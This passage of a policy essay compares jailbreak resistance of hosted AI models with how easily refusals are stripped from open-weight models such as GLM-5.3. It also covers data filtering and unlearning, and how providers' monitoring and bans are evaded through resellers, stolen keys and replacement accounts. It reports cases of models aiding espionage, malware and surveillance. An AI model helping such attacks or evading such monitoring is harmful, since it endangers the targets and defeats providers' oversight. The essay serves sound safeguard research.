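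Safeguards appear to improve mainly through the work companies put into them. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of development, including Anthropic's launch of its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI's layered defences for ChatGPT Agent that July. AISI also says differences in robustness usually depend on "how much company effort and resource" has gone into defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

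In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better, although some people had predicted that smarter models would recognise harmful requests and refuse them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at AISI, attributes the large gains to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. So although the weak results for Grok and Gemini are good evidence that some widely used safeguards don't work, they are poor evidence that hosted models can't be safeguarded effectively.

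### Experts against the strongest safeguards

FAR.AI's test left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues note that these can be especially effective against the best-defended models but cost much more to run. AISI's specialists look for new attacks as part of their daily work, so their testing is a better measure of what a skilled and persistent attacker can do.

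AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, but it also found that jailbreaks were getting harder to find for some models and some kinds of request. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

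The time needed to jailbreak a model rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours, according to Davies, who calls time a rough measure. This compares only two models, and the first broke quickly because an attack AISI already knew from public sources worked on it. Progress was also uneven. Davies says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

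In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, the number of hours an expert needs to find one becomes a less useful guide to how hard a model is to break.

In the spring, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

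AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's findings by the security vendor Penligent. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and did not seem to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones.

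These findings seem to conflict with the leaderboard, where neither GPT-5.5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had a universal jailbreak in any domain. The methods explain much of the difference. FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks built from common techniques, while AISI's experts developed attacks for the specific system they were testing. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had dealt with the jailbreaks reported before launch. Both sets of results can be right, but together they show that the $14,000 figure is a poor guide to experts' costs, since a few hours of a specialist's time would normally cost much less.

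AISI's published times therefore show that biological safeguards have become harder to break. They don't show the same for cyber safeguards, which experts could still break with a few hours of work in 2026. This matters for the objection because someone who cites biology to defend hosted models, or cyber to criticise them, may be generalising from only the evidence that supports their view.

Specialists disagree about the prospects for these safeguards. Gleave spent a decade working on such attacks and mostly believed that defenders couldn't win. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over a long conversation, because the model has to understand the harmful aim and keep helping through thousands of words without triggering any monitor. Davies is more pessimistic about dedicated attackers. He has seen them develop more sophisticated methods each time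 the defences improved, and thinks a solution is still a long way off.

Their views are closer than they sound. Gleave's argument is strongest where a monitor can detect harmful help when it appears. He is much less optimistic about dual-use work, which has both harmful and legitimate purposes and includes much of cybersecurity. AISI's quick successes there fit his account fairly well.

Premise 1 concerns real attackers as well as researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These cases show that people outside laboratories try to jailbreak models and sometimes succeed, but not how often the best safeguards stop them, because failed attempts are much less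 likely to become public.

### Developers' own tests and the cost of false positives

Developers know more about their safeguards than anyone else, but what they publish is hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's most intensive safeguard testing so far, including an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips. OpenAI says it will continue the search while the model is in use. It also reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models.

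The computing time measures effort, and OpenAI could use a great deal of it without finding the attacks that matter, whereas AISI's researchers found their attacks in hours. The tenfold increase in blocking is more informative, but "potentially harmful" activity can include legitimate work. OpenAI accepts that the stricter safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool.

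AISI worked on earlier versions of these defences, with Anthropic on its Constitutional Classifiers and with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to Davies, his team found attacks, reported them and helped each company fix them. Timm and colleagues say the current safeguards are still imperfect but have proved much more robust than those early versions in tests by FAR.AI and others.

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses, could provide another check. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But participants must sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses the company has already fixed. Each company also grades the reports itself, against criteria that participants can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this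 gives companies a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is, since companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing.

A lack of published jailbreaks from a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard has held. Anthropic has recently set up a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, and can publish the finding after coordinating the timing with the company.

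Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta offer less, because they exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in the issue, since they want companies to change how they handle reports, and Gleave's organisation tests models for many of the developers concerned. However, their descriptions of the programmes' terms are easy to check against the published rules.

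A safeguard can also look strong because it blocks too much. FAR.AI scored models on whether its jailbreaks worked, so a model that refused every question would have scored perfectly. This matters for Fable 5's biology result, because FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, before Anthropic narrowed its very broad biology classifier. The test doesn't show whether the narrower version is equally hard to jailbreak.

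When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model. He thinks companies can use such broad safeguards in biology but not in cybersecurity. Malicious code can closely resemble ordinary system software, and companies earn much of their revenue from programmers. That may be one reason cyber safeguards remain easier for experts to break.

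*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare. It recommends that developers publish false-positive rates on shared sets of harmless questions, along with how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, for each major way of using a model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. A regulator needs both figures to distinguish a safeguard that blocks mainly harmful requests from one that also blocks many harmless ones.

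Letting customers retrain a hosted model can also weaken its safeguards. Researchers have used fine-tuning services to undo some closed models' refusals, but the clearest evidence, on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, is too old to show whether the services offered in 2026 have the same weakness. FAR.AI tested only ordinary API access, so its results don't settle the question either. A provider that lets customers retrain its model should have to test the retrained versions, with the service's other safeguards in place, before claiming they are as well protected as the original.

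### Equally easy to break?

Premise 1 is true. Specialists can break even the best hosted safeguards, and some hosted models can be broken with few resources by combining public techniques. A hosted model that resists universal jailbreaks may also have narrower weaknesses, like the one that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026. Anyone who opposes open release on the grounds that hosted models are secure is relying on a false claim.

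The equivalence claim also requires hosted models to be about as easy to break as open ones. Gleave says that a determined expert needs weeks to break the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for a leading open-weight model. Davies also reports much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can change. The contrast between weeks and hours depends on Gleave's account, and AISI's six-hour success against GPT-5.5 suggests that this account overstates the strength of hosted models' cyber safeguards. But AISI used a specialist team, and a novice using common jailbreaks would have failed against GPT-5.5 in FAR.AI's tests.

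The objection's strength therefore depends on which hosted model its proponents choose for comparison. They can reasonably ask why a government would block an open model for its weak chemical safeguards but leave Grok 4.5 on the market. That question has much less force if they compare the open model with Fable 5.

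## How well safeguards survive the release of the weights

Comparing an open model with Grok 4.5 or Fable 5 also requires knowing how much protection the open model has. A private copy keeps only the protection stored in its weights, which could be a tendency to refuse or a gap in its knowledge. In recent tests, removing the tendency to refuse took minutes for one model and cost a few thousand dollars for a much stronger one. Filling a gap in knowledge seems to be harder.

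### Removing the refusals

In May 2026, Financial Times reporters used a tool from GitHub to strip the refusals from Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3. This took less than 10 minutes and no specialist hardware, according to their report, carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. Working with Alice, an AI safety group, the reporters also found that a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 would discuss a chemical attack and write code for stealing credit card details.

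The reporters showed how quickly somebody can remove refusals, but they didn't say whether the answers were correct or whether the altered Llama was as capable as the original. Llama 3.3 was also more than a year old by then, but newer models may be no harder to alter. The tool's creator told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

The creator also says that users have made more than 3,500 altered models with the tool and that people have downloaded them 13 million times, though a download count doesn't show why people wanted the models. Google did not dispute the weakness and called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

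A larger study, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), did check whether altered models kept their abilities. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 versions and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. They rated answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

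The limit on lost ability matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. When the researchers dropped the limit, one attack cut the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may comply with any request but is unlikely to be much help. The study shows that attackers can avoid such damage. But MMLU-Pro doesn't test the skills needed to build a weapon, and a convincing answer can be wrong, so the scores don't measure how much practical help an attacker would get.

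*Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a University of Waterloo press release about the study, describes the 21 models as among the most popular with open weights. None had more than 8 billion parameters, so they were far smaller than the models at the centre of the 2026 dispute. Five were variants of a single Llama model with extra defences, and several were base models, which have had little or no refusal training. One model scored 0.64 before any tampering. The researchers also ran a few attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them about as easy to alter. They didn't report how long the attacks took or how much they cost.

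Removing refusals matters more when a model has more dangerous abilities. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared the dangerous abilities of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in biochemistry and hacking, with and without safeguards. The models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and the gap between the two versions grew with model size.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

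The strongest evidence about current models comes from two releases by the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model available at the time, with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An attacker who wanted help with such tasks would have had no reason to tamper with the model. The result is evidence about Z.ai's training choices, and a developer can train an open model to refuse more. A missing refusal is also not always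 a fault, since hosted models' refusals hindered Hugging Face's own investigation after the July break-in.

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. In August it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and it gave selected security partners access first, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes.

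In September, Anthropic published its own tests of the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google Chrome's code into working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders, succeeded in 56, according to Kumari's (2026) *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 therefore gives an attacker much more capability than removing them from a small Llama model.

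The unaltered model declined a plainly malicious request and refused more than 90% of the harmful requests on two standard benchmarks. But two prompting techniques that did not change the weights got it to help with a harmful hacking task 64% and 92% of the time. A copy that the researchers had altered by abliteration helped every time.

The alteration took about 2,200 hours of computing on AI chips and cost about $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026). It cut the refusal rate to about 3% and 2% on those two benchmarks, and to 12% on another. In Anthropic's tests, the altered copy matched the original on scientific ability and lost only a few per cent on some of the hacking tests.

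That price is several times what FAR.AI estimated an efficient attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. So some hosted models are cheaper than GLM-5.3 to break for the first time. But a jailbreak of a hosted model has to get past the provider's safeguards at every use, whereas an altered copy keeps working. Several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, and anyone who downloads one pays nothing for the tampering but still has to pay to run it. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, points out that this takes a great deal of computing power.

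Ahmed also finds the results unsurprising and notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in them. CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.3 provides a partial check. CAISI called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the US frontier, which Anthropic says broadly matches its own findings. That agreement covers only the model's abilities, so Anthropic is still the only source for the refusal figures. The published altered versions leave little doubt that people can remove the refusals, whatever the exact rates.

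Anthropic reports that the same techniques failed against its own safeguarded Claude models. However, outsiders can't abliterate Claude because they don't have its weights, and classifiers may account for some of the safeguarded models' resistance. The comparison fairly describes what an attacker faces in each case, but it doesn't show that Claude's refusal training is stronger than Z.ai's.

Some commentators think the alarm about open models' hacking skills is overdone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint evaluation in July by the US and UK safety institutes, which found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choosing on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. Stripping a model's refusals matters little if the model lacks the dangerous skill. This is a good argument about Kimi K3 but a weaker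 one about GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's run of the same benchmark.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data doesn't depend on refusals. An attacker who wants the missing knowledge has to train the model on it, which is harder than weakening refusals in a model that already has the knowledge.

The main evidence that this works comes from O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They put training data through several stages of filtering to remove text related to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power they then spent on training, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The resulting models knew much less about biological threats, and they withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning aimed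 at restoring the knowledge. (A step is one small update to the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack using thousands of training steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, the need for computing power won't stop many attackers. Collecting suitable training texts might be harder, especially for someone who can't tell a useful paper from a useless one, but the researchers say it is unclear how much of a barrier this would be.

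An attacker can also get around a safeguard without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. Models that can search the web may find such documents themselves. But human experts search for technical information better than novices do, so a model ignorant of the subject may also search badly. Casper and colleagues think this is plausible but know of no direct test in large models.

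Filtering also has drawbacks. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, warned in the Financial Times report that a model without dangerous knowledge might fail to recognise malicious use. That is a reasonable worry about a hosted model, which can refuse requests it recognises as misuse and whose users can't remove the refusal. It matters less for an open model, because a determined attacker can remove the refusal.

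Filtering training data doesn't always work. OpenAI filtered dangerous material from the training data for gpt-oss, but its own researchers found the filtering ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues, who suspect that success depends on the details of the filter. This is hard to check because developers seldom publish how much data they removed. It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filtering.

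The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls careful curation of training data currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. This judgement carries some weight, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Stephen Casper was a lead writer of that document and O'Brien co-wrote both the experiment and the review that praises it.

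### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when the developer removes an entire scientific or engineering domain. It doesn't produce lasting protection when the developer wants to remove a narrow scientific topic or change a general tendency, such as how toxic a model's language is.

Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is in specialist literature that most users never ask about. A developer can remove that literature from the training data and still sell a good coding assistant or translator. Biologists with legitimate reasons to study dangerous organisms get a less useful model, but they can give it the documents they need.

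Hacking ability is more closely tied to ordinary programming. Someone who wants to fix a flaw in a program and someone who wants to exploit it both have to find it and understand how the program works. If a developer removed every text that taught these skills from the training data, the model would probably become worse at writing and checking software, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Casper and colleagues treat filtering out abilities that help both attackers and defenders as an unsolved problem.

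Models can also gain skills by being trained on tasks rather than documents. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking this way, in controlled environments, according to Axios. Filtering the training documents wouldn't have prevented this. Z.ai could have skipped this task training, but anyone with the weights and enough money and expertise could do something similar.

### Unlearning and tamper resistance

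Filtering has to happen before the main training, so a developer who discovers a mistake afterwards may have to start again. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further. Developers can aim it at particular subjects, but it has proved far easier to reverse than filtering. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and suggest that training applied after a model has learned something may be fundamentally limited in how deeply it can remove that knowledge.

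Tamper-resistant training tries to make refusals or unlearning last longer. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack has less effect. Their inventors often report that these defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Each step usually covers more than one example, so the gap is smaller than it first appears, but the independent results are still much less encouraging.

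Hossain and colleagues applied seven of these defences to three models. Most made little or no difference to how harmful the models became under attack. One, TAR, lowered the average harmfulness of an attacked Llama model from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. A version of Llama that TAR's inventors had published was less harmful in the worst case, but it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Few people would choose a model so much less capable, and some of its apparent safety may come from being worse at answering anything.

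The defences did better against weak attacks. The researchers limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful. Against this attack, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This could protect a hospital or business that fine-tunes a model for ordinary work and unknowingly includes a few harmful examples. Booster made almost no difference against a full-strength attack on the same model.

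These results concern defences that try to preserve refusals, so they aren't evidence against filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding certain unlearning methods to a filtered model stopped it from using documents supplied in the prompt, but attackers could undo those methods by tampering. Casper and colleagues know of no tamper-resistant defence against attacks that supply such documents.

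Another proposal is to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals receives wrong instructions. Researchers have struggled to make the false beliefs hold across different questions without affecting what the model says about related subjects. Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make tampering burdensome, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard.

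### Testing a model at its worst

If people can remove a model's refusals, its developer can assume they will and assess how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, whose release it had delayed in July 2025 for extra safety testing. It fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and judged that the result added no substantial danger.

Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. OpenAI's test was based on the assumption that people would make such versions, so their existence doesn't show that the test failed. It would have failed if someone had got substantially more dangerous help from an altered copy than OpenAI's researchers got from theirs.

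A developer's test of the worst case could underestimate the danger if the researchers didn't try hard enough, or if attackers later found better techniques. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of well-chosen fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can raise a model's abilities well above the level its developer advertised. The test also covers only the dangers that the developer includes. Its result is therefore an estimate of the worst case given the methods and tools of the time.

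Few developers publish even that much. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Transformer reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Google told the Financial Times that its open models undergo rigorous internal safety evaluations. A person close to Meta said the company assesses its open models' capabilities and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently. It is unclear from these statements whether either company tests altered copies of its models.

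Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 resembled a worst-case evaluation but came after the release. The altered copy kept almost all of the model's hacking ability, which suggests that strengthening refusals during Z.ai's two-week delay would have done little to reduce the danger. A worst-case test during those two weeks could have helped Z.ai decide whether to publish the weights at all.

This way of testing also means that, to meet a robustness requirement, an open developer has to show that the risk is acceptable without its model's refusals. Developers of less capable models can often show this. No developer has to show that the refusals will survive, which nobody can currently do.

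### What an attacker still has to overcome

Safeguards still provide some protection after a model's weights are released, but how much depends on who is attacking and what they want. The table compares a novice who downloads a copy someone else has altered with a skilled team that does its own tampering.

| Protection | Novice with a published altered copy | Skilled team |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's classifiers, account checks and logs | Absent | Absent |
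| Refusal training | Largely gone | Minutes to remove from Llama 3.3, about $4,400 for GLM-5.3 |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Gone if someone has already undone them | Dozens to several hundred steps of fine-tuning |
| Filtering of biological data | Must find the right documents and know how to use them | Thousands of steps of fine-tuning and a supply of specialist texts |
| Filtering of hacking data | Not shown to work | Not shown to work |

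If a skilled team retrained a filtered model on the missing biology literature and published the result, novices could download it as easily as they now download models without refusals. Filtering therefore lasts best when the people who can reverse it have reasons not to share the result.

Justin Cappos's dismissal of safeguards on open-weight models is nearly right about refusals facing a deliberate attacker, but too sweeping about biological knowledge that has been carefully filtered out of the training data. A developer that must show its open-weight model has some resistance to biological misuse can filter the data and test how much retraining the model withstands. There is no comparable method for hacking skills like GLM-5.3's, so a developer whose model has them would have to publish a less capable model or keep the weights private.

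## What rate limits, monitoring and account bans add

One reply to the double-standard objection is that the provider of a hosted model can see what its users send, and that this is itself a protection, which we overlook if we only ask whether a jailbreak exists. Someone attacking a hosted model has to send every attempt to the provider, while a team that strips the refusals from a downloaded model works in private, so nobody sees its failed attempts.

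### From a flag to a ban

Providers can set a rate limit, which caps how much an account can use the model in a given period. This slows down a long search for a jailbreak and gives the provider more time to notice it, though it doesn't stop any particular request.

When a classifier blocks a request or marks it as suspicious, the provider can record a flag against the account. A few flags are weak evidence of misuse, because classifiers produce false positives and a virology student might set off several in an afternoon, but fifty in a day are harder to explain. Once an account has enough flags, an automated system or a human reviewer can examine its history and ban it.

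Investigators then look for other accounts that the same people control. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives several examples from misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two linked units that it associates with Iranian security agencies. When it banned a group of accounts used to monitor Chinese dissidents, it found a second group through infrastructure both had used.

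This process mainly burdens attackers who fail often. The search that Timm and colleagues priced tests each candidate jailbreak with eight requests, so trying 1,000 candidates in one domain means sending at least 8,000 harmful requests. Adaptive attacks also query the same live model repeatedly.

An invented example shows what bans might add to the cost. Suppose a search triggers 10,000 flags and the provider bans an account after 50. The attacker needs 200 accounts, and if each costs $5, the bans add $1,000. In general:

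added cost = (flags triggered ÷ flags allowed per account) × price of an account

The attacker's added cost is very sensitive to these assumptions. If identity checks raised the price of a usable account to $100, the same search would cost an extra $20,000. If the provider also found and banned four unused accounts each time it banned an active one, the attacker would need 1,000 accounts instead of 200. But if reviews were so slow that each account could trigger 500 flags before being banned, the attacker would need only 20 accounts, which would cost $100 at $5 each.

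Bans also add less where the other safeguards are weak. Suppose every test request triggers a flag, accounts still cost $5, and the provider still bans an account after 50 flags. If one candidate in 16 works, an attacker who tests each on eight requests will send about 128 requests before finding it, which takes three accounts and costs $15. If one in 1,000 works, the attacker will send about 8,000 requests and spend $800 on 160 accounts. A provider can't make up for a poor classifier with bans, particularly since a classifier that misses a harmful request won't flag it either.

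FAR.AI's prices leave all this out because the formula Timm and colleagues used has no term for banned accounts or their replacements. Their figures therefore probably understate what an outsider would pay to break a model whose provider bans persistent offenders. How much they understate it depends on how strictly each provider enforces its rules, which the leaderboard doesn't measure. A private copy of an open-weight model adds no such cost, because nobody can ban its user.

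### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic has published more detail than most developers about the misuse it finds. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had found and the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. The total number of banned accounts was higher, because the analysis covered only those with enough detail to study. Anthropic's share of misuse caught can't be worked out from a list of banned accounts.

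They also found that the most dangerous users often looked ordinary in the kind and number of hacking techniques they asked about. These users stood out because they had connected the model to other tools and let it carry out long sequences of steps by itself. A provider that looked only for the accounts with the most flags could miss them.

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News (2025), and Anthropic banned the attackers'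 accounts.

Guru and colleagues write that by then the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and that the model had prepared tens of thousands of internal records for the attackers to copy. Monitoring ended the group's use of those accounts, but too late to protect these targets.

The September 2026 report also describes five cases of research that could support biological weapons development. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they were to do the work at a military institute. By investigating this one request, Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where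 the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies what it had found.

The other cases are less encouraging:

- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models confined this work to two of Anthropic's weakest, and the company estimates that the help was mainly clerical.
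- Someone used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. No classifier blocked it.
- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely without interference, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons. The company banned them for using Claude from unsupported countries.

Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm, so the five cases are not foiled attacks. They do show that a provider can notice ambiguous work and look into it, partly because, as CBS News points out, it oversees the system its models run on.

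Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose the cases and has a commercial interest in them. Some of the details are unflattering, including a surveillance case in which Claude complied with the user's requests over many sessions without any intervention. The report is reasonably good evidence that monitoring finds some serious misuse, but it doesn't show how much goes unnoticed.

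### How banned users come back

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they made more than 16 million exchanges in total through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By that count, having to obtain accounts didn't stop them, and each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges.

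The problem seems to have grown since. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. When the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool.

The campaigns show that a large organisation can get thousands of accounts, but they don't show that it could ask thousands of questions about nerve agents before losing those accounts. A developer copying Claude's abilities mostly asks it to write code or reason through problems, and a classifier for biological or chemical threats is unlikely to flag such requests.

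Smaller groups can get access too. Resellers offer Claude to people Anthropic would turn away, and the orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key, the credential that lets its software use the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief doesn't pay the provider for the account, and the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name.

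Bans also do not always last. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days and was using new consumer subscriptions within weeks. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts connected with the platform as it finds them.

However, a new account doesn't get a user past the classifiers. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards were spoiling the results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected. Similarly, the chikungunya platform started sending biology questions to more permissive models. In both cases the safeguards protected the model that had them, which is some success for the provider, but the users moved to other models. How much this reduces the danger depends on what those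 models can do.

### Late bans, private data and weak identity checks

People who raise the double-standard objection can answer that a ban comes after the harm. The report on misuse describes two cases that support this. A consultant in Mali apparently used a single Claude subscription to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local computers with local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban ended the consultant's use of Claude for design and engineering but did not affect the system itself. Before Anthropic banned its accounts, a group in Yemen had built its own offline simulation tools and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

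Cyberattacks can be too fast for any reviewer to stop. One criminal group took about three hours to get from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems. A provider that reviews flagged accounts the next morning won't prevent an attack like that, so it needs a classifier that blocks the request immediately.

Another gap arises when a provider's privacy terms say it keeps no prompts or answers. The chikungunya platform used a service with such terms to hide what its users were asking, and those users continued to reach Claude through similar services after the bans. A classifier can still screen requests that aren't stored, but if one looks suspicious, investigators can't read the user's earlier ones.

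The identity checks are also fairly weak. Anthropic can require users to verify who they are if it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail, so a user may face the check only after attracting suspicion. Checking everyone at the start would make replacement accounts harder to get, but it would inconvenience many harmless users and wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a verified customer's credentials.

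Supporters of monitoring can reasonably reply to all three complaints that serious projects need repeated use. Each question about materials, failures or what to try next gives the provider another chance to notice the project. The Yemeni group came back to Claude within hours to find out why its rocket test had failed. If Anthropic had already banned the group, the group would have had to get that help elsewhere or do without it.

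A long record of use can also reveal misuse that no single request does. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 false personas on dating apps, but its instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and the deception was not visible in any one exchange. A Russian buyer of military goods asked for price quotes and help with tender documents, and each request looked routine on its own.

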